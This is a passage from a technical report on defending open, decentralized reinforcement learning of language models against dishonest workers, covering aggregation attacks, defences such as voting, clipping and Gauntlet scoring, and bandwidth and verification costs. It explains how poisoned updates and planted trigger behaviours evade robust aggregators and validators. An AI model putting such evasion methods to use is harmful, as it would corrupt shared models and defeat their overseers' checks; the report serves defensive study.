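### Small deviations that agree with each other

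Researchers have known since 2019 that small, coordinated deviations can defeat rules based on distance. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2022) describes one such attack, called A Little Is Enough. For every weight, the dishonest workers estimate the mean and standard deviation of the honest values, and all send the mean minus z standard deviations. They choose z so that enough honest workers lie farther below the mean than they do. With three dishonest workers in ten, this gives z = 0.18.

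Suppose a policy has a million weights with equal noise. An honest vector lies about 1,000 standard deviations from the mean, because its noise adds up across the weights, but the attackers' vector lies only 180 away. A rule that gives less weight to distant vectors will therefore favor the attackers over the honest workers, and Krum may return the attackers' vector. The attackers' deviations are identical, so they don't cancel as the honest workers' mostly do.

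Özfatura and colleagues showed that the attack does its damage by pushing in nearly the same direction every round. On CIFAR-10, the cosine similarity of its direction between rounds was 0.94, where 1 means the same direction. When they reversed the attack's sign every other round, training with the trimmed mean converged normally.

Planted behaviours are a special case of the same problem. If a behaviour appears only after a rare trigger, or doesn't affect the reward, as with the planted phrase in poisoned completions, then μ is close to zero in that direction, so honest gradients do little to cancel the attackers' gradients.

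*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) distinguishes strong rules, which achieve the best possible limit on error, from weak ones, which later attacks have circumvented. Strong rules stop many attacks that don't adapt to them, but attackers can adapt. In *Stealth by Conformity* (2025), the attacker trains with a loss that combines the malicious goal with resemblance to honest updates, and adjusts the balance using feedback from the aggregation process. This raised the attack's success rate by an average of 47% against nine robust defences. Workers in an open network get plenty of feedback because they all download the new weights and can test the effect of their last update.

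### The Normalized attack

A limit on error restricts a step's direction only when the true gradient is longer than the error. An error half the gradient's length can turn the step by at most 30 degrees, but an error longer than the gradient can turn it in any direction. Reinforcement learning is vulnerable because honest workers' gradients are noisy, so a robust rule has to tolerate errors as large as that noise.

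Fang, Wang and Gong (2025), in *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*, built an attack around this weakness. Earlier attacks maximized the distance between the combined update with and without the attack, but distance can be a poor measure of harm. If the correct update is (1, 0), an attack that changes it to (3, 0) moves it by 2 without changing its direction. One that changes it to (0.7, −0.7) moves it by only 0.76 but turns it by 45 degrees. The Normalized attack therefore maximizes

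$$\left\|\frac{F}{\|F\|}-\frac{\hat F}{\|\hat F\|}\right\|$$

where F is the combined update without the attack and F̂ is the update with it. Dividing each by its length leaves only the angle.

Many robust rules have no usable derivative, so the attacker searches by trial and error in two stages:

1. **Direction.** Start with the honest combined update, scaled to length 1, and add λΔ. By default, Δ is −1 for every weight whose average gradient is positive and +1 for every weight whose average is negative. Raise λ while the angle grows, and lower it otherwise.
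2. **Length.** Keep the direction and search in the same way for the length that turns the combined update most.

This choice of Δ shifts the update to every weight by the same amount, so the updates to weights with small gradients reverse first. For example, with an honest direction of (0.99, 0.14) and λ = 0.5, the dishonest vector is (0.49, −0.36). Its larger component still has the same sign as in the honest direction, which helps it get past the filter.

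The tests used 30 workers, nine of them dishonest, on Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Inverted Pendulum, a pole-balancing task with continuous actions. Fang and colleagues compared the plain average with the trimmed mean, the median, the geometric median, FedPG-BR and FLAME, which clusters updates by direction, clips them and adds noise. They also ran four older attacks: random actions, random noise and two that maximize the change in the combined update.

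The Normalized attack was the only one that did serious damage to FedPG-BR on all three tasks. On Cart Pole, it cut the reward from 500, the maximum, to 101.4. FedPG-BR had withstood an informed attacker in its original tests, but that attacker didn't aim its shift against the gradient. The Normalized attack also cut the reward under median aggregation on Lunar Lander, from 219.3 to −33.3.

These results are for an attacker who sees every worker's update and knows the server's rule. When the attacker saw only the dishonest workers' updates, the FedPG-BR reward on Cart Pole still fell to 242.6. The attack also worked when it began halfway through training, and when random noise made rewards differ between workers. Fang and colleagues offer no theory of how much damage the attack can do, and the largest policy they tested had about 5,000 weights. Still, their results are the best evidence so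 far that a convergence theorem and a good record against simple attacks do not make a rule safe in practice.

### Training several policies and voting

Fang and colleagues propose a defence that works with any robust rule. The server assigns workers to groups by hashing their identifiers, and each group trains its own policy. When the system has to act, each policy proposes an action. The system takes the most common proposal if actions are discrete, or the geometric median of the proposals if they are continuous.

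The proof for discrete actions rests on the fact that one dishonest worker can corrupt only one group. If the winning action has v₁ votes and the runner-up has v₂, corrupting a group can take one vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. The action therefore can't change if the number of dishonest workers is at most

$$n'=\left\lfloor\frac{v_1-v_2-t}{2}\right\rfloor$$

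where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. For continuous actions, if n′ workers are dishonest and there are G groups, with n′ below G/2, the action moves by at most 2w(G − n′)/(G − 2n′). Here w is the largest distance between any group's proposal and the combined action before the attack. With five groups, the limit is 2.7w for one dishonest worker and 6w for two.

In the tests, five groups with robust rules performed about as well as plain averaging did without attackers. On Cart Pole, FedPG-BR's score under the Normalized attack rose from 101.4 back to 500. The defence also worked when 40% of the workers were dishonest.

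But the proof doesn't explain these results. Even when all five groups vote the same way, it guarantees the action against only two dishonest workers, and the tests had nine. A guarantee against nine would need at least 18 unanimous groups, which would leave fewer than two workers per group. The robust rules inside the groups evidently explain much of the robustness, since groups that used plain averaging remained vulnerable. Separately trained policies may also make mistakes in different situations, which would often keep the vote right even when several policies are poor.

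Voting is less practical for a language model. Five copies of a 32-billion-parameter policy take 320 GB at two bytes per weight, and all five have to run for every token. Each policy also learns from only a fifth of the workers.

The guarantee is weak for text as well. Several next tokens are often reasonable, so honest policies will split their votes. With a split of 2–1–1–1, n′ is zero and one dishonest worker could change the token. Even if the policies agreed on 99% of a 10,000-token answer, 100 positions would be open to attack, and each changed token would affect every later vote.

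A system could instead have each policy write a complete answer, then vote on the final results. This can work for mathematics, but it doesn't protect the reasoning or apply to open-ended writing. It also leaves the network with several policies when the goal was probably to publish one.

### Attackers who share nothing

Most older attacks require dishonest workers to exchange information, and some assume they can see honest updates, which normally go only to the server. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) removes both requirements. Each dishonest worker computes its own honest update and subtracts from it a vector of length m in the same direction. The worker calculates m from the published models alone. For each weight, it takes the median change between consecutive models and adds four times the typical deviation from that median. These values form a vector whose length is m.

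The attack assumes that successive models eventually differ by about as much as honest workers' updates do, so attackers can use the published weights to estimate how large a deviation can pass as normal. Because every attacker uses the same method, their deviations align without communication.

With 20% of workers dishonest, Mouri and colleagues measured these losses of accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percentage points:

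| Defence | Accuracy without attack | Loss under XFED |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 81.6% | 21.9 |
| Median | 82.4% | 26.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 80.4% | 51.2 |
| FLAME | 84.3% | 67.5 |
| FLTrust (trusted reference gradient) | 80.2% | 8.8 |

FLAME is newer and more elaborate than the median but did much worse. Keeping the server's rule and the honest updates secret doesn't stop this attack. The attack also works without communication between attackers, but that matters less on an open network, where one operator can easily coordinate many accounts. Mouri and colleagues tested the attack only on classifiers, so its strength in reinforcement learning is unknown.

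### Momentum and clipping

If attackers hide in honest noise, one remedy is to reduce the noise. With worker momentum, each honest worker sends a running average of its gradients:

$$m_t=(1-\beta)\,g_t+\beta\,m_{t-1}$$

With a momentum coefficient of β = 0.9, independent noise shrinks to about 23% of its original size. In the ten-worker example, the spread among honest workers would fall from 0.125 to 0.029, and a worker that kept sending 0.8 would stand out. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that momentum combined with a suitable robust rule drives the average squared gradient towards zero, at a rate of order σ√((α + 1/K)/T).

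They also introduced centered clipping, which uses the previous round's combined vector v as a reference and limits how far each worker can pull away from it:

$$v_{\text{new}}=v+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(m_i-v)\,\min\!\Big(1,\frac{r}{\|m_i-v\|}\Big)$$

With v = 1 and a radius r of 0.2, the rule treats −10 as 0.8 and returns 0.95, so the loud attack has the same effect as the quiet one. In tests on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, clipping with momentum gave the best results against almost every attack.

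Özfatura and colleagues then found a way around it. Attackers can work out the reference v from the published weights and the learning rate, place their vectors close to it, and add a component perpendicular to the update. This reduced accuracy by up to 33%. Momentum also helps the attackers keep a steady direction. For the A Little Is Enough attack, the cosine similarity between rounds rose from 0.94 to 0.999 at β = 0.99. Özfatura and colleagues responded by clipping the workers' vectors in successive groups, each with a different reference that is harder to predict.

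Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* that far-off vectors still bias the result after clipping, and that the bias grows with the honest spread and the dishonest share. If 30% of workers send such vectors in one direction, and no honest vector is much farther out than the rest, the squared error is 0.75σ². Their own rule gives vectors beyond the radius no weight, so it would ignore −10. But 0.75σ² is also the lower limit for any rule at that dishonest share, so attackers who stay within the honest spread can still do comparable damage.

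These clipping rules have been tested only on images, but a form of momentum has also been tested in reinforcement learning. Plain momentum is less suitable there because old gradients come from old policies, which produced different rollouts. Ganesh and colleagues correct for this by having each worker generate an extra rollout from a policy at a random point between the last two. The worker uses this rollout to estimate how the gradient has changed, then adjusts its running average.

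The tests used only simple attacks that weren't designed to stay within the spread of honest updates. Nobody seems to have tried the Normalized attack on the method, though it would be a natural test because an attacker against this method can change only a step's direction. Momentum also helps less on a network with high turnover, since new workers have no past gradients to average.

### Averaging before the rule

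Pre-aggregation instead reduces the noise within a single round. Two such methods are nearest neighbour mixing and bucketing, which randomly groups the vectors and passes the group averages to the robust rule.

Mixing and bucketing both have limits when many workers are dishonest. According to Wang and colleagues, mixing improves a rule with coefficient κ when the dishonest share is below κ/(8 + 9κ), which is always less than one ninth. Bucketing in pairs can halve the dishonest share that a rule tolerates, from 50% to 25%, because each dishonest vector may spoil a different pair.

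Jordan and colleagues use bucketing in a reinforcement learning method, combining it with Krum or the geometric median. They set the bucket size by dividing the maximum share of dishonest workers the rule can tolerate by the expected share. In their tests, three of 13 workers were dishonest, so the formula gives buckets of two for the geometric median but only one for Krum, which amounts to no bucketing.

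The bucketing method performed almost as well under attack as plain averaging did without one, on both Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. The strongest attack chose vectors that would cancel the honest ones in a plain average. To cancel them, three attackers facing ten honest workers must each send about −3.3 times the honest mean, which is easier to spot than a small deviation. The tests therefore don't show how well bucketing handles attacks that stay within the normal variation among honest workers' vectors.

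### A trusted reference gradient

In FLTrust, the server computes its own gradient from a small set of trusted data and filters out updates that point in a different direction. FLTrust was the most reliable defence in tests by Mouri and colleagues, but they object that a federated server shouldn't hold users' data. Ganesh and colleagues raise a similar objection to servers that sample their own rollouts.

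The objection is weak for an open network that trains on public mathematics problems, because the server can generate its own rollouts and check the answers without seeing anyone's private data. But this takes more compute than in supervised learning, where the server can reuse the same trusted examples. In reinforcement learning, it needs fresh rollouts whenever the policy changes. If one rollout's gradient has noise σ and the true gradient has length 0.05σ, the server must average 400 rollouts just to make the noise in its reference as small as the true gradient.

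None of the reinforcement learning studies described here uses a trusted gradient to vet workers. FedPG-BR and ByzPG use the server's own rollouts only to reduce noise. A reference gradient would also protect poorly against planted behaviours, because a small push towards such a behaviour would hardly change the angle between an update and the reference.

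## What changes when workers train for many steps before reporting?

Sending a full gradient after every optimizer step is slow over ordinary internet connections. Large open networks therefore let each worker train alone for many steps and report only the total change in its weights, called a pseudo-gradient. A server can apply the same robust aggregation rules to pseudo-gradients, but those from honest workers can be much farther apart than single-step gradients.

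### From local steps to an outer step

At the start of a round, worker k copies the server's weights θ. It then takes H steps with its own optimizer, usually a version of Adam. In reinforcement learning each step needs new rollouts, which the worker generates with its latest local weights. If it finishes with weights θ_k, it sends

$$u_k=\theta_k-\theta$$

The server combines these vectors into one vector ū and passes it to an outer optimizer, which treats it as a gradient. DiLoCo, a common method for training language models this way, uses a form of momentum:

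$$m_{\text{new}}=\beta m+\bar u,\qquad \theta_{\text{new}}=\theta+\eta\,(\bar u+\beta\,m_{\text{new}})$$

In *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) found that removing this momentum from DiLoCo raised the final loss of a 512-million-parameter model from 2.76 to 2.87.

Momentum also prolongs the effect of an attack. With β = 0.9, a false vector that enters ū in one round moves the weights by 1.9 times its size in that round and by another 8.1 times its size over later rounds, even if the server expels the sender immediately.

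SparseLoCo, proposed by Sarfi and colleagues, replaces the shared momentum with a buffer on each worker. The worker sends only the largest entries of its pseudo-gradient and keeps the rest in the buffer for later rounds, so expelling a worker also removes its buffer.

This compression is a problem for some robust rules, such as the coordinate-wise median. If each worker sends 64 of every 4,096 entries and 20 workers take part, each weight receives 0.31 nonzero values on average. Its median is zero unless about half the workers pick the same entry, so the rule would discard most of what honest workers send. The geometric median avoids this problem because it treats each vector as a whole.

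### How honest workers drift apart

Suppose a policy has one weight w and two honest workers with different tasks. Worker A's reward falls below its maximum by (w − 1)²/2, and worker B's by (w + 1)²/20. Their average reward is highest when w is about 0.82. With a step size of 0.1 and one step per round, plain averaging of their updates converges to this value.

With 30 steps per round, the compromise between the two workers settles at 0.57. Worker A covers 96% of the distance to its own optimum in each round and then has little left to gain, while worker B is still moving, so the compromise shifts towards B even with no attacker present. The vectors that the two workers send also grow, from ±0.018 to ±0.41. A filter that keeps both honest vectors therefore needs a radius more than 20 times as wide, and an attacker can send a dishonest vector anywhere within it.

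But each round now covers 30 steps, so the wider radius makes the damage look worse than it is. If the steps are small, the workers' shared progress grows in proportion to H, the number of steps per round. Independent noise partly cancels, so it grows only as √H. Differences between updates that come from the workers' different tasks grow in proportion to H, as the shared progress does.

Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, prove a guarantee that fits this picture. With a good robust rule and carefully chosen step sizes, the squared gradient falls to the order of

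$$\alpha\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{H}+\zeta^2\right)$$

and stays there however long training runs. Here σ² is the noise in one local step and ζ² is the mean squared distance between the honest workers' true gradients and their average. If σ² = 30 and ζ² = 1, the floor is 31α for one local step, 2α for 30 and 1.1α for 300. An earlier analysis by Data and Diggavi had given an error that grows in proportion to H.

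Local steps weaken the guarantee only under some conditions. The step size has to shrink as the number of local steps, H, grows, or the workers' models drift apart. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) gives a limit on H, beyond which the extra error from local steps outweighs the savings in communication. For workers with very different data, the limit is roughly the square root of the limit for workers with identical data. If workers with identical data could take 100 steps, those with very different data could take about 10, ignoring constants.

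Reinforcement learning adds a source of drift that these results don't cover. Allouah and colleagues assume that each worker samples from a fixed distribution, but a worker's rollouts come from its own changing policy. Suppose every worker faces the same hard problem, which the initial policy solves 1% of the time. In a first group of 16 rollouts, about 15% of honest workers find a solution and the rest learn nothing. The successful workers then solve the problem more often, so their later steps reinforce the solution. By the end of the round, the honest vectors may form two clusters, and a median would follow the larger one, which comes from workers that haven't learned to solve the problem.

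### The floor that remains when honest workers differ

Taking more local steps does not reduce ζ². Suppose seven workers train on mathematics and three on programming, and the three send updates that make the policy slightly worse at mathematics. The three may be honest, or they may be attackers making it worse on purpose. The server errs if it includes their updates when they are attackers or excludes them when they are honest.

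*Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (Ruan, Wang and Liu, 2026) proves matching upper and lower bounds for this setting, so a better aggregation rule cannot remove the error floor.

One way to avoid the floor is to let clients' models differ. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning*, Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026) have all clients train a shared network while each fits a private last layer to its own data. Once the private layers account for the differences between clients, honest clients' updates to the shared network become more alike, and the remaining error shrinks with more data and more rounds. The proof assumes that the right shared network can fit every client, and that each client solves for its last layer exactly.

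A network training a single policy can't use private layers, but it can bring ζ to zero by drawing every worker's prompts at random from one pool.

Open networks also combine only some of their workers' vectors each round, and if the server chooses those workers at random, most of them can turn out to be dishonest. If 10% of a large network is dishonest and the server picks 15 workers at random in each of 20,000 rounds, there is a 49% chance that dishonest workers have a majority in at least one round. By the condition that Allouah and colleagues derive, the server would need 47 workers per round to be 99% sure that the dishonest share never exceeds 40%.

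### Gauntlet: scoring each contribution by its effect

The open networks that combine pseudo-gradients choose workers by testing them. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, built a system called Gauntlet for pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Anyone could join without approval. In each round, a validator does the following:

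1. **Fast checks.** Each worker must upload its vector on time and in the right format. It also sends two weights from each block of its model, which show whether its copy is more than about three updates out of step. A failure multiplies the worker's trust factor μ by 0.75.
2. **Loss score.** For a few randomly chosen workers, the validator measures the model's loss on random training text, applies a scaled-down version of the worker's vector, and measures the loss again. The score is the reduction.
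3. **Assigned-data test.** Each worker must train on text that the validator assigned to it. The validator checks whether the vector reduces the loss more on that text than on random text, and moves μ towards +1 if so and towards −1 if not.
4. **Selection.** The validator multiplies μ by a rating based on the worker's loss scores. The 15 workers with the highest products get equal weight in the update, and the others get none.

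The rating uses workers' ranks because raw loss scores vary greatly from round to round, even for a worker that behaves the same way each time. The assigned-data test is meant to catch workers that copy someone else's vector. A copied vector lowers the loss no more on the copier's assigned text than on other text, so the test comes out positive about half the time and μ stays near zero. An honest worker that passes 70% of the time has a μ of about 0.4. But the test records only which of the two loss reductions is larger, so a copier might pass by adding a small training step on its assigned text to the stolen vector.

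Gauntlet scales every selected vector to the same length, averages them and keeps only the sign of each entry, so every weight moves by the same amount. The server doesn't use a median or trimmed mean. Lidin and colleagues consider that many of the more sophisticated robust methods need too much computation or converge too slowly.

Equal lengths stop a worker from winning with a huge vector, but the sign step helps an attacker who chooses its targets. Suppose a model has a million weights and each honest vector has length 1, spread evenly, which makes 0.001 per weight. Where all 14 honest workers agree, their entries add up to 0.014, and one attacker can reverse about 5,000 weights. Where their signs are random, the typical total is 0.0037, and the attacker can reverse about 70,000. Each reversed weight then moves as far as any other. (This ignores the compression that Gauntlet's workers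 also use.)

The main run trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model for 20,000 rounds. On three standard tests it scored 51.0%, 71.4% and 59.2%, compared with 51.0%, 71.9% and 58.9% for a model the team trained centrally for the same number of steps. The open run may have used more text, since workers could process as much as they liked. Lidin and colleagues estimate that it used 100 to 200 billion tokens, compared with 120 billion for the central model.

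The validators used vectors from 15 workers per round but could score only five workers. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that a worker with a good record could therefore send a harmful vector and have it applied before anyone scored it. Their simulations tested a worker with more data and a worker that had fallen behind, neither of which was trying to do harm.

### Covenant-72B: the same tests at a larger scale

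The 72-billion-parameter run with about 20 participants, mentioned at the start of this report, also used Gauntlet, combining it with SparseLoCo (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). Each worker had at least eight data-centre graphics cards and took 30 local steps per round. Training used about 1.1 trillion tokens.

The run kept the test on assigned and unassigned text. It also scaled the vectors relative to their median length, so that a vector 50 times as long as the median could not dominate the average. With 20 vectors of equal length, three colluding workers can push the average by 0.15 of that length in any direction. This push is small if honest vectors mostly agree, but if only a tenth of their squared length is common signal, the signal is 0.32 of a vector's length and the push is nearly half as long as the signal.

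On average, 24.4 workers submitted vectors in each round, and the server used vectors from 16.9 of them. The server accepted at most 20 and deliberately kept spare workers available, so the difference doesn't measure cheating. At least 70 workers contributed over the run. The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's older LLaMA-2-70B, which had trained on nearly twice as much text.

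These results show that strangers can train a large model through pseudo-gradients when enough of them want the reward, but they provide less evidence about sabotage. Both Gauntlet tests measure average loss, and a worker that trained properly on its assigned text plus a few poisoned documents could lower the loss on both samples. The validator would then rate that worker as a good contributor.

### Can a validator score a policy update by its reward?

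In pretraining, the loss score takes little compute. The validator runs the same text through the model with and without the contribution, which cancels most of the noise. In reinforcement learning, the equivalent score is the gain in expected reward. To measure this directly, the validator has to generate new rollouts from both policies.

Suppose a contribution raises the success rate from 50% to 51%. With n independent rollouts from each policy, the standard error of the difference is

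$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{n}+\frac{0.25}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.5}{n}}$$

A gain of 0.01 equals two standard errors when n is 0.5/0.005² = 20,000 rollouts per policy. With that many rollouts, the measured gain would pass a two-standard-error threshold only half the time. Passing it 98% of the time takes 80,000 rollouts per policy. Detecting a gain of 0.001 takes a hundred times as many rollouts as detecting a gain of 0.01, and Gauntlet applies a scaled-down vector, which would make each gain even smaller.

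A worker that used 512 rollouts per step, as INTELLECT-2's trainer did, would generate 15,360 rollouts over 30 local steps. The validator would generate more than that to check the resulting update. Scoring 20 contributions against one shared baseline would take 420,000 rollouts per round.

Using the same prompts for both policies helps a little. If the prompts' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the number falls from 20,000 to about 13,000. Using the same random seeds helps only with short answers. If the two policies choose a different token once in a thousand positions, fewer than 1% of 5,000-token answers stay identical to the end.

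The validator could use less compute by reusing one batch of trusted rollouts. For each contribution, it would compute how much more or less likely the changed policy is to write each rollout, and weight the rewards by that ratio. This takes one pass over finished text and no new generation, but it becomes less accurate as the policies diverge. If the log-probability of each token changes independently by about 0.001, the ratio for a 10,000-token rollout varies by about 10%, and around 200 rollouts are enough to detect the one-point gain at two standard errors. If it changes by 0.01, the validator needs about 34,000 rollouts, and the method loses its advantage.

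The method might therefore work for small updates and short answers. More local steps make it less accurate because they move the policy farther. The validator would have to keep its rollouts secret, or workers could fit their updates to those rollouts. Nobody seems to have tested the method on updates from strangers. Neither version detects a planted phrase, because the phrase leaves the reward unchanged.

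### Federated GRPO: weights that clients report themselves

Three methods apply GRPO to language models in federated learning, where clients keep their prompts private. *FedMOA* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2026) lets clients combine several rewards, such as correctness and format. *FGRPO* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) favours clients that have recently improved. *Fed-GRPO* (Guo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) favours clients whose rewards vary most, since equal rewards provide no training signal.

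In all three, clients train for several local steps and send their model changes or new weights. They also report a statistic that the server uses to decide how much each client counts:

| Method | Reported statistic | Client's share of the average |
|---|---|---|
| FedMOA | Weight w that the client gives to correctness | Proportional to exp(1/(w + 0.000001)) among clients with the same kind of task |
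| FGRPO | Mean reward | Proportional to exp(h/T), where h is the improvement over the client's own past and T falls from 2.5 to 1.5 |
| Fed-GRPO | Mean and standard deviation of rewards | Proportional to the standard deviation |

None of the three papers includes dishonest clients in its theory or main experiments, and the server has no private prompts to check the statistics against.

FedMOA is the easiest to exploit. It treats a low w as a sign of progress because a client lowers w once its answers are mostly correct. If four clients report 0.5 and a fifth reports 0.05, the exponents are 2 and 20, and the fifth client gets more than 99.999% of the weight. Since 0.05 is an allowed value, even an honest client could dominate its group by accident. The server then averages the groups in proportion to their numbers of training examples, so that client would control its group's share of the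 final model.

In FGRPO, a client can lie about its rewards without reporting an impossible value. The server compares each report with a running average of that client's earlier reports, then divides the difference by a measure of volatility that the main experiments cap at 0.2. A client that alternates between reporting 0 and 1 therefore appears to improve sharply every second round. With the experiments' other settings and four honest clients whose rewards hold steady, the lying client gets 80% of the weight in those rounds and 1.5% in the rounds between.

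The error floor in FGRPO's convergence theorem reflects this concentration. It multiplies the usual terms for noise and client differences by exp(2h_max/T_min), where h_max is the largest improvement score and T_min is the lowest value of T. For the alternating client, this factor is about 260. Chen and colleagues discuss it as a trade-off between selecting good clients and stability, not as a weakness that an attacker could exploit.

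Fed-GRPO better limits the effect of a false report, provided the server checks that each reported standard deviation is within range. When rewards are 0 or 1, the standard deviation can't exceed 0.5. If four clients report 0.2 and a fifth reports 0.5, the fifth gets 38% of the weight. Without the range check, the fifth could report 100 and get 99%.

The means matter too, because the server averages them and sends the result to all clients, which then concentrate on prompts where they are behind that average. An absurd mean does little damage, because it inflates the reported spread between clients as well as the average. Each client divides its gap from the average by that spread, so all prompts end up with nearly the same weight and the adjustment merely stops working.

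As published, these methods use weighted averages without a robust rule, so a client can control the result by sending a large enough vector, even if it reports its statistics truthfully. If the server limits the length of each vector, a client can still determine most of the update by reporting a false statistic that gives it 80% of the weight.

Ignoring the reports would lower accuracy. Guo and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model and averaged its scores on five mathematics tests. Plain federated averaging scored 37.1%, weighting by standard deviation raised this to 38.0%, and adjusting the prompts raised it to 39.1%. Central training reached 40.2%. Clients that trained alone averaged 37.5%, slightly above plain federated averaging, so combining honest updates did not help by itself. Each client in this experiment had problems of a different difficulty. On an open network that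 assigns prompts at random, the clients would be more alike and the reported statistics would probably help less.

### No open reinforcement learning run yet

No published reinforcement learning run appears to have combined pseudo-gradients from strangers. The closest work, *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, may be the first to show that DiLoCo-style reinforcement learning works for language models. PULSELoCo, the paper's compressed variant of DiLoCo, matched the original on mathematics problems with four models. The experiments measured learning and communication but did not test resistance to dishonest trainers.

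On open networks, Covenant AI combined strangers' pseudo-gradients to pretrain Covenant-72B and collected strangers' rollouts for reinforcement learning on grail. Covenant-72B was later fine-tuned offline, using example conversations instead of rewards.

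## What does each design require in computing, bandwidth and trust?

Lower resource requirements are probably one reason why open networks have collected rollouts instead of pseudo-gradients for reinforcement learning. Generating text takes less memory than training, and a finished text is small to send and quick to check. However, this design requires everyone to trust a central trainer.

### Computing and memory

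INTELLECT-2 spent about 4.5 times as much computation on generating rollouts as on training, so outside workers' machines did about 82% of the work and the organisers' cluster did 18%, not counting the checks. Having workers compute the gradients too would have taken at most that 18% off the organisers' cluster. Jaghouar and colleagues expect training's share to shrink further. On harder problems, more groups of rollouts fail completely, so workers must generate more rollouts for each one the trainer uses.

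A machine that only generates text needs the policy's weights, usually at two bytes each. A machine that trains also needs gradients and the optimizer's state. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) notes that Adam's state is twice the size of the weights. At four bytes per number, training takes 16 bytes of memory per weight: 4 for the weight, 4 for its gradient and 8 for Adam's state.

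An 8-billion-parameter policy then takes 16 GB to run and 128 GB to train, before counting the working memory that either job needs. An RTX 3090, with 24 GB, can run it. Even a data-centre card with 80 GB cannot train it at this precision, and Arun and colleagues hit that limit in their tests. Larger policies are hard to fit on consumer hardware in both designs. INTELLECT-2's policy takes 62 GB to run, which requires three RTX 3090s working together, and would take about 512 GB to train, which requires at least seven 80 GB cards.

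Workers that compute updates can save memory with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest fixed. This also makes the updates they send smaller, but the policy can change only in ways that the added weights allow.

### Bandwidth

INTELLECT-2 took 14 minutes on average to broadcast 62 GB of weights, at about 590 megabits per second. In the main run, workers then needed about 29 minutes to deliver enough accepted rollouts for a batch, and the trainer took about 21 minutes to train on it. A full batch was ready about 43 minutes, or two training rounds, after the broadcast began. The trainer worked on rollouts from older weights in the meantime, so the slow broadcast caused almost no idle time but made the rollouts stale. In a preliminary test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, delays of up to four steps did no visible harm.

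Most of such a broadcast is redundant, according to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*. Policies usually run on 16-bit weights, which can't reflect a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight's value. At a typical learning rate, Adam moves a weight by about 0.000003 per step, so a weight of 0.01 needs about 13 steps in the same direction to move the 0.00004 that changes its 16-bit version. The trainer keeps a 32-bit copy in which the small changes add up.

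Across five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, about 99% of the 16-bit weights did not change between consecutive training steps, although about 99% of the gradient's entries were nonzero. PULSESync, which uses this finding, sends workers only the weights that changed. In live runs on grail with 7-billion-parameter policies, the average transfer was 108 MB instead of 14 GB, and checksums confirmed that workers rebuilt the trainer's 16-bit weights exactly. A new worker still needs one full copy of the weights.

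Nobody seems to have measured PULSESync's compression on a 32-billion-parameter policy. INTELLECT-2 took eight optimizer steps per broadcast. In smaller models, more than 98% of the weights stayed the same over eight steps. If the additional weight changes over eight steps halved PULSESync's usual compression to about 40-fold, INTELLECT-2's 14-minute broadcast would take about 21 seconds.

The idea also shrinks pseudo-gradients, but by a smaller factor. A worker using PULSELoCo sends only the entries large enough to change a 16-bit weight and saves the rest for later rounds. With a 7-billion-parameter policy and eight local steps, each worker sent about 5% of the entries, and each entry took four bytes plus the space needed to encode its position.

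| Transfer for a 7-billion-parameter policy | Full size | Compressed | Bandwidth needed, full | Bandwidth needed, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights to a rollout worker | 14 GB | 0.14 GB | 20 Gbit/s | 0.2 Gbit/s |
| Pseudo-gradient from an update worker | 30.5 GB | 1.77 GB | 44 Gbit/s | 2.6 Gbit/s |

The bandwidth columns give the network speed needed to keep graphics cards busy 90% of the time, with 50 seconds of computing between transfers. The live weight transfers were smaller than the 0.14 GB in the table because those runs used a lower learning rate. The pseudo-gradient sizes are byte counts rather than measured network transfers, because each experiment ran inside a single machine.

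Doubling the interval between transfers halves the required speed. Pretraining networks use long intervals for this reason, but reinforcement learning has less room to lengthen them. In these experiments, workers generated rollouts from the weights shared at the start of each round, so the rollouts became staler with each additional local step. Training stayed stable with up to eight local steps for three of the models and up to four for the other.

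Uploads differ even more than downloads. A rollout with a TOPLOC fingerprint takes about 12 bytes per token, four for the token and eight for its share of the fingerprint. A worker that generates a thousand rollouts of 4,000 tokens each therefore sends 48 MB. On a home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second, this takes 19 seconds, compared with 12 minutes for a compressed pseudo-gradient and over three hours for a full one.

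### The cost of proof

INTELLECT-2's validators usually finished within a minute because they checked only a sample of the texts, with one pass over each. Updates have no comparable shortcut, since a validator has to recompute a gradient to confirm it. To confirm a pseudo-gradient, it has to repeat every local step in order, because each step starts from the weights the previous one produced. If the worker hands over its rollouts, the validator can skip generating them but still has to repeat the training. Cryptographic proofs would avoid the repetition, but Arun and colleagues cite a proving time of about 15 minutes for one training step of a model with only 125 million parameters.

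Their own system, Verde, gives the same job to two or more workers and investigates only if the results differ. A referee, which can be a small computer, then finds the first point of disagreement. Suppose two workers disagree after 1,000 training steps:

1. Both send checksums of their weights and optimizer records at every hundredth step. The checksums agree at step 300 and differ at step 400.
2. Both repeat those 100 steps and send a checksum at every tenth. They agree at step 340 and differ at step 350.
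3. Both repeat those ten steps and send every checksum. The first difference appears after step 347.
4. Both repeat step 347 and send a checksum for each operation within it, such as a matrix multiplication. The referee finds the first operation on which they differ.
5. If they disagree about which operation comes next or what went into it, the referee consults the model's specification and the earlier checksums. If they disagree only about the result, it computes that one operation itself.

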